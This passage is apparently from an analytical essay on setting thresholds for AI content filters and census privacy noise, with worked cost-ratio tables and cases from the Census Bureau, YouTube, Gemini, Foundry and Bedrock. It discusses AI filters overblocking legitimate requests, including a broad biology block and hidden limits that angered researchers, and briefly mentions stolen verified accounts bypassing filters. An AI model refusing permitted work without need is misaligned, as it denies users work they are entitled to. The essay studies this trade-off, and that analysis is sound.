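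Operators also keep changing filters after release. The security company Sangfor put a new filter into production at the end of March 2026. By June, the company had found 15 kinds of threat that required changes, and automatic retraining had dealt with 14 of them, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Retraining can change the filter's scores, so the same cut-off may block different requests. If each of 14 updates raised the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, each increase would be too small for most tests to detect, but the total would be 0.7 points. The operator should therefore compare each new version with the original release as well as the previous version. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, concludes that running one involves continuous measurement and feedback. Its operators treat each policy change as a new version that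 colleagues review before release.

### Trial releases of protected data

A statistical office can't easily run a shadow deployment, because it doesn't see most of what people do with its tables. It can instead publish a trial version and let users test it on their own work.

Before the US Census Bureau published the results of the 2020 census, it ran the answers from the 2010 census through its new noise-adding system and released the output. IPUMS NHGIS, a project that distributes census data, put the new tables side by side with the original 2010 ones so that users could measure the differences for the places and groups they studied. Comparisons by users matter because noise damages small counts first, and a statistical office may not know which small counts people depend on.

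The trials led the Census Bureau to change what it measured. *Latest Privacy-Protected Demonstration Data and Metrics* (2020) announced new error measures for more types of area, for outliers and for particular uses of the data, all added in response to users. The Bureau was also changing the system, and *New Privacy-Protected Microdata Files* (2020) highlights new processing for data on American Indians and Alaska Natives.

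All the early trials used the same epsilon values, 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing. Because the level of privacy protection stayed the same, users could see the effect of changes to the system. In April 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) released a version with values of 10.3 and 1.9, close to those it expected to use in the final release. It also published a version with the old values, so users could see how much accuracy the higher values added. Users had until 28 May to respond.

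Users could not tell from the comparison exactly how much of a difference came from the new noise. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) explains that the original 2010 tables already contained changes made by an older privacy method, and that the Bureau had to keep the extent of those changes secret. The memorandum warns that the same epsilon would not give the same accuracy for the 2020 census. Each trial release also reveals a little more about the people in the 2010 data.

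In June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned the Bureau from adding noise to any of its statistical products. Under the order, quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau is to prefer coarser categories and suppress data only as a last resort. The earlier trials measured the damage from noise, so they can't show how much users will lose under the new rules. In August, Bureau officials conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). A trial release with coarser categories would let users check which of their analyses still work.

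## How operators choose a setting

A trade-off curve shows how much usefulness is lost at each setting, but operators still have to choose one. Some assign a weight to each kind of mistake. Others set a limit on one kind, or follow a limit fixed by law or policy, and accept the resulting rate of the other. These methods can lead to very different settings for the same filter, especially where usefulness falls steeply.

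### Putting a price on each mistake

Write c_FP for the cost of a wrong block and c_FN for the cost of a miss. If an item has probability q of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − q) × c_FP on average, and letting it through costs q × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If letting something harmful through is as bad as blocking something harmless, the operator blocks whatever is more likely than not to be harmful. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the operator blocks anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

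Suppose harmless scores follow N(0,1), harmful scores follow N(3,1), and one request in 100,000 is harmful. The odds that a request with score t is harmful are then e^(3t − 4.5) / 100,000. If a miss costs R times as much as a wrong block, the best cut-off is

t = 1.5 + ln(100,000 / R) / 3

| Cost of a miss, in wrong blocks (R) | Cut-off | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 0.1% | 49% |
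| 10,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 98.8% |
| 10,000,000 | −0.04 | 51% | 99.9% |

If an operator uses a ratio of 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the filter blocks about 220,000 more harmless requests and about two more harmful ones in every million requests.

The choice between those ratios may rest on a guess. Suppose a wrong block costs a user $1 in lost time, and the operator fears a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If one missed request in a million leads to that disaster, a miss costs $10,000 on average, and the operator should block 1.2% of harmless requests. If one in 10,000 does, a miss costs $1 million, and the operator should block 23%. Nobody has data to distinguish these two probabilities, so the outcome depends on a dispute over the cost of disaster. In *Imbalanced classification*, Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) note that the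 costs are unknown in most applications, and that assigning them is sometimes difficult or even immoral.

Misjudging the share of requests that are harmful has the same effect. If only one request in a million is harmful, the best false positive rate at a ratio of 1,000,000 is 6.7% instead of 23%.

When a filter has only a few settings, the setting given by the cost rule can stay the same through a large change in the costs and then shift abruptly after a small one. In the toy service with three cut-offs, going from 0.8 to 0.5 blocked about 17 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, and going from 0.5 to 0.3 blocked 640 more. The rule therefore gives 0.5 for any cost ratio between 17 and 640. Just above 640, the setting changes to 0.3 and utility drops from 94% to 30%.

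### Limiting one kind of mistake

The Neyman-Pearson rule lets an operator choose a setting without deciding how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. It limits how often one kind occurs and makes the other as rare as possible within that limit. An operator who cares most about usefulness can cap the false positive rate and maximise detection, as Sharma and colleagues did for Anthropic's chemical weapons filter. If preventing harm matters more, the operator can fix the detection rate and accept the resulting loss of usefulness.

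Either choice still implies a price, which the operator can read from the slope of the trade-off curve. With the same bell curves and one harmful request in 100,000:

| Rule | False positive rate | Detection rate | Implied cost of a miss, in wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap false positives at 1% | 1% | 75% | 8,400 |
| Cap false positives at 5% | 5% | 91% | 65,000 |
| Detect 99% | 25% | 99% | 1.2 million |
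| Detect 99.9% | 54% | 99.9% | 12 million |

An operator who sets a 99% detection target gives a miss about 140 times as much weight as one who sets a 1% cap, though both settings sound reasonable. Promising 99.9% detection with this classifier implies a ratio of 12 million, so an operator who would never defend that ratio in public should probably not make the promise.

A cap on false positives also keeps an operator from crossing a jump, while a detection target can force the operator across it. In the toy service with the automated message, 600 of the 1,000 harmless requests score exactly 0.40 and 100 score higher. An operator with a 20% cap on false positives has to stop at 0.40, where the filter blocks only 10% of harmless requests. If an operator has a detection target instead, and the last harmful request needed to reach it scores 0.39, the cut-off has to drop below 0.40 and utility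 falls to 30%.

A better classifier mainly reduces harm if the operator caps the false positive rate, and mainly helps legitimate users if the operator sets a detection target. Suppose an improvement moves the two bell curves from 3 to 4 standard deviations apart. The detection rate then rises from 75% to 95% under a 1% cap, while the false positive rate falls from 25% to 5% under a 99% detection target.

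Operators need to leave room below a cap. Feng and colleagues warn that a filter tuned to meet a limit exactly on test data has a substantial chance of exceeding it in the wider population. Suppose the filter may block at most 1% of harmless items, and the operator picks a cut-off that blocks exactly 10 of 1,000 harmless test items. The chance that the true rate is above 1% is then about 58%. To bring that chance below 5%, the cut-off has to block only four of the test items.

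Some operators want to limit both false positives and missed detections, which may be impossible. In the bell-curve model, no cut-off gives a 1% false positive rate and 99% detection unless the averages are at least 4.65 standard deviations apart. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) proposes leaving uncertain cases undecided and referring them for further assessment. The method was tested on data used to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A standard method that capped one error rate at 25% left the other well above 25%. The new method typically kept both below 25% among the people it classified, but someone still has to decide the remaining cases.

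### Limits fixed by law or policy

A fixed limit saves the operator from estimating the harms of filtering too much or too little, and a company under commercial pressure can't quietly loosen it. It works best where the filter would block almost nothing legitimate, as with material that sexually exploits children.

Its weakness is that whoever writes the limit may not know where utility collapses. Suppose a law required an epsilon of 0.1 for every published list of categories. That would be tolerable for the long-tailed catalogue in the earlier example, which would still cover 68% of people, but ruinous for the even one, which would lose 98% of its categories.

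### The Census Bureau's epsilon for 2020

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, the economists Abowd and Schmutte (2018) apply a version of the cost rule to public statistics. They advise a statistical office to choose the level of privacy at which the marginal cost of more privacy equals the marginal benefit. Abowd also worked at the Census Bureau, but the paper does not represent the bureau's views.

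Their example is federal money for disadvantaged pupils, which about 13,000 US school districts receive according to how many eligible children they have. If the Bureau added Laplace noise to each district's count, some districts would get too much money and others too little. Abowd and Schmutte priced each unit of epsilon at $1,400 per child, roughly what identity theft costs a victim. The best setting is then

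ε = 2.52 / w^(1/3)

where w is the weight that society puts on privacy relative to accuracy.

| Weight on privacy (w) | Epsilon | Typical error per district | Error per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| 1 | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| 16,000 | 0.1 | $63,000 | $18 |

Abowd and Schmutte give the errors in the last row because privacy advocates typically recommend an epsilon below 1 and much closer to zero. The weight of 16,000 follows from their formula. At that setting, the error per pupil would equal the cost of about a week of school lunches.

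Disagreement about values matters less here than in the content filter. Because of the cube root, a hundredfold change in w changes epsilon and the error by a factor of only 4.6. In the bell-curve example, a hundredfold change in the cost of a miss multiplied the false positive rate by 20. The $1,400 price is still a placeholder, because nobody knows how much identity theft a unit of epsilon causes.

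For the 2020 census, a committee of Census Bureau officials chose epsilon largely in response to complaints about the trial releases. The Census Bureau (2021) announced on 9 June that this group, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, had set it at 19.61 for the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. The total consisted of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. In the April trial, the total had been 12.2.

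Data users had objected that the April version was less accurate for tribal areas and that its errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones. They also wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, small towns and how many homes were occupied. The Bureau spent most of the extra epsilon on population totals and on race by ethnicity, for areas larger than a single census block. It also changed how its software processed the noisy counts, so part of the improvement did not require weaker privacy.

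The committee refused some users' request for nearly perfect accuracy for individual blocks. The Bureau said that such accuracy would make a working privacy system impossible. People who rely on block-level figures therefore bore much of the remaining loss of accuracy.

Respondents bore the loss of privacy. Epsilon is a worst-case limit on that loss across everything in the release. An epsilon of 17.14 allows one person's record to make a published result about 28 million times as likely, so the limit by itself guarantees almost nothing. Abowd and Schmutte point out that the actual loss also depends on the data and on what outsiders know. The epsilon of 19.61 is not comparable with the values in the school example, because that example covers a single count per district.

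To its credit, the Bureau published trial data, named the complaints it had acted on and promised to release its code. However, people who wanted accuracy could use the trial tables to measure how much they had lost, while respondents had no similar way to see how much privacy a higher epsilon would take from them. This probably pushed the Bureau towards a setting that favoured accuracy.

### The ban on noise

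In June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise, replacing the choice of epsilon with a policy limit. The order took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

The published order gave no reason for the change (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026). Bureau officials later said that noise erodes trust because the advanced methods are hard to explain. They called the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail a policy choice.

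They are right that no formula can settle that balance, but the order restricts the method of protection, not the amount. A publisher that cannot add noise can only make categories coarser or leave data out, and both can remove small groups entirely. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd said that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. APDU, an association of data users, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order has already indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a large household survey.

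Accounts conflict on how much data will eventually be lost. According to attendees' notes seen by Talking Points Memo, officials at a conference in Boston on 2 August confirmed that the Bureau would withdraw entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports from the same session that no data products were being discontinued. Both accounts could be true if a product survives with fewer tables. One official said that small populations are the hardest to protect and have historically been hurt the most by privacy measures.

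### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube normally has people check many of the videos that its software flags. When the pandemic sent reviewers home in March 2020, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff could check or let software remove far more. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

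YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as MyJoyOnline reports, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube therefore restored about 163,000 videos, four times as many as before.

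That is only 1.4% of the removals, but the number of mistakes is at least that high, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly removed 5.7 million videos. The true number is probably lower, since people whose videos broke no rules have more reason to appeal. YouTube also said that its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software in a normal quarter, so wrong removals in the millions are plausible.

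Creators bore this loss. YouTube reduced it by assigning extra staff to appeals and, in most cases, not issuing strikes (penalties against an account) for videos that no person had reviewed. Under the cost rule, YouTube reduced the harm from each wrong removal and then removed more videos. It did not report how much harm the additional removals prevented, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

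### The levels that Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer

Companies that sell access to AI models let app developers choose how strict some filters are, and that choice affects the people who use the apps.

| Service | What the filter grades | Available levels | Default | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Probability of harm | Off, block few, block some, block most | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Any developer |
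| Microsoft Foundry | Severity of harm | Block high; medium and high; or low, medium and high | Medium and high | Approved customers |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence that content is harmful | None, low, medium, high | Medium for most categories in the console | Any developer |

Google's *Safety settings* cites the model's "inherent safety" as the reason for its default. An earlier version of the page gave "Block some" as the default for every category. Google has therefore moved much of the filtering into the model's training, where developers can't adjust it. Google still blocks core harms, such as content that endangers children, whatever setting the developer chooses.

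According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can move between the three filter levels, but only "managed customers" can apply to turn the filters off, and Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers. Microsoft applies the same medium default to text, image and audio models. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains Amazon's levels, and the information about the default comes from another company's documentation, Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*. According to Turbot, filters against attempts to manipulate the model start at "high".

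The names of the levels are easy to misread. Amazon names its levels for the filter's strength, so "low" is its loosest active filter, while Google names its levels for the content they block, so "block_low_and_above" is its strictest. A developer who moves an app between the two services and keeps the word "low" would switch from the loosest active filter to the strictest, or the reverse.

A filter's effect also depends on whether it scores the probability that content is unsafe, the severity of the content, or both. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may find the second sentence more severe. A filter that scores only probability could block the milder sentence and allow the other. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version for business customers that scores probability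 and severity separately and uses both by default.

With only three active levels, moving the setting by one level can cross the whole range where usefulness falls steeply, as with the five-level rating in the bell-curve model. Google Cloud offers some customers a finer option that blocks nothing automatically but returns the scores, so that developers can apply their own rules. Otherwise, the companies leave developers to measure how each level affects their own traffic. Google tells them to test carefully, and Microsoft recommends repeating measurements after adding a filter.

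### Avoiding one setting for everyone

The cost rule gives a single cut-off only if the harm from a miss, the harm from a wrong block and the prior chance of being harmful are the same for every request. When these differ, operators can do better by separating users or requests into groups and giving each group its own cut-off. The table starts from the bell-curve example in which a miss is treated as 1,000,000 times as bad as a wrong block.

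| Arrangement | Assumption | Result for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| One setting | None | 23% blocked |
| Verified access | Harmful requests are 100 times rarer among verified users | 1.2% of verified users' requests blocked |
| Fallback | A weaker answer costs the user a tenth as much as a refusal | 51% sent to the weaker model, a loss equal to refusing 5% |
| Human review | People decide every request that scores between 0.67 and 2.33 | 1% blocked, 24% delayed |
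| Separate settings by subject | 1% of requests concern biology, including all the harmful ones | 79% of biology requests blocked, none elsewhere |

Verified access, such as Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, helps people whose legitimate work looks most dangerous, but it can make things worse for students and independent researchers who cannot qualify. Once verified researchers leave the general pool, a larger share of the remaining requests in their field is harmful, so the cost rule gives a stricter cut-off for those requests. Verification also fails if an attacker steals or borrows a verified account.

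If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, each wrong block does less harm to the user. This is one way to justify blocking more requests to keep a wide safety margin. It only works if the weaker model cannot provide the dangerous help, and users lose more from a wrong block as the gap in ability between the two models grows.

Human review adds information that the score lacks, but it takes a lot of labor when harm is rare. In the example, people would have to read about 240,000 of every million requests to find two or three harmful ones. A second, more careful classifier can do most of this screening, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Operators can also have people review only the blocks that users challenge, as YouTube did, although most users never appeal. Reviewers may also suddenly become unavailable.

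Using separate settings for each subject reduces the overall false positive rate from 23% to 0.8%. This benefits everyone outside biology, but biologists lose most of their access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer separate settings for categories such as hate and sexual content, so a developer can loosen one filter without changing the others. Google suggests, for example, that video game dialogue may need a looser filter for dangerous content. These categories are based on kinds of harm, but a medical or scientific app may need settings based on its users' field instead.

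Operators can also combine these methods. An operator could apply a strict filter only to biology, send blocked requests to a weaker model and let verified biologists bypass the filter. Training a model to give safe partial answers further reduces the usefulness lost to the remaining blocks.

### When harm could be catastrophic

The case for accepting a large loss of usefulness is that the harm from a miss can be irreversible. Nobody can undo an epidemic, and an operator cannot take back dangerous instructions it has already given out. A person whose question goes unanswered can usually ask elsewhere or wait, and the operator can loosen the filter after a few months of experience. When the cost of a miss is very uncertain, the cost rule uses the average, and a small chance of an enormous loss can account for most of that average. If one expert puts the ratio at 10,000, another puts it at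 1,000,000, and the operator trusts them equally, the average is 505,000. The best false positive rate is then about 17%, much closer to the 23% implied by the higher estimate than to the 1.2% implied by the lower one.

Waiting for a more precise filter also has a cost, which was Anthropic's reason for launching Fable 5 with a broad block on biology.

The same reasoning can also support a looser filter, because harmless requests may help prevent disasters. Suppose one wrongly blocked request in 100 million would have contributed to a vaccine or a detection method that averts the $10 billion disaster. That adds $100 to the average cost of a wrong block, which had been $1. If a miss costs $1 million, the ratio of the two costs falls from 1,000,000 to about 10,000, and the best false positive rate drops from 23% back to 1.2%. Nobody can measure a probability of one in 100 million either, but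 leaving out this benefit while counting the unlikely harms of answering biases the result towards blocking.

Wrong blocks can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher can work around one refusal, but researchers in a field where most requests are blocked may give up on the tool. A single block can also end a long agent task. Some users who leave will move to services with weaker filters. If attackers can get the same help there, the strict filter prevents less harm than its detection rate suggests. Anthropic made this point about security flaws that much weaker models could also find.

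Loss of trust is harder to measure. People who have met many pointless refusals may stop reporting problems or look for ways around the filter. The hidden limits on Fable 5 angered researchers who had accepted the visible ones. Both sides of the dispute over census noise appeal to trust. The Commerce Department told NPR its order would "maintain public confidence in our data", while APDU says the order upends processes developed over decades to build public trust.

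A large loss of usefulness is easiest to defend when the filter is the main obstacle to the harm, and when the people it blocks have a good alternative or can get verified quickly. The operator should also state how heavily its setting weighs a missed harm against a wrongly blocked request, and set a date for reviewing it. Without a review date, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent, because the operator would be blamed for a disaster but often doesn't see the scattered users who lose out from its caution.
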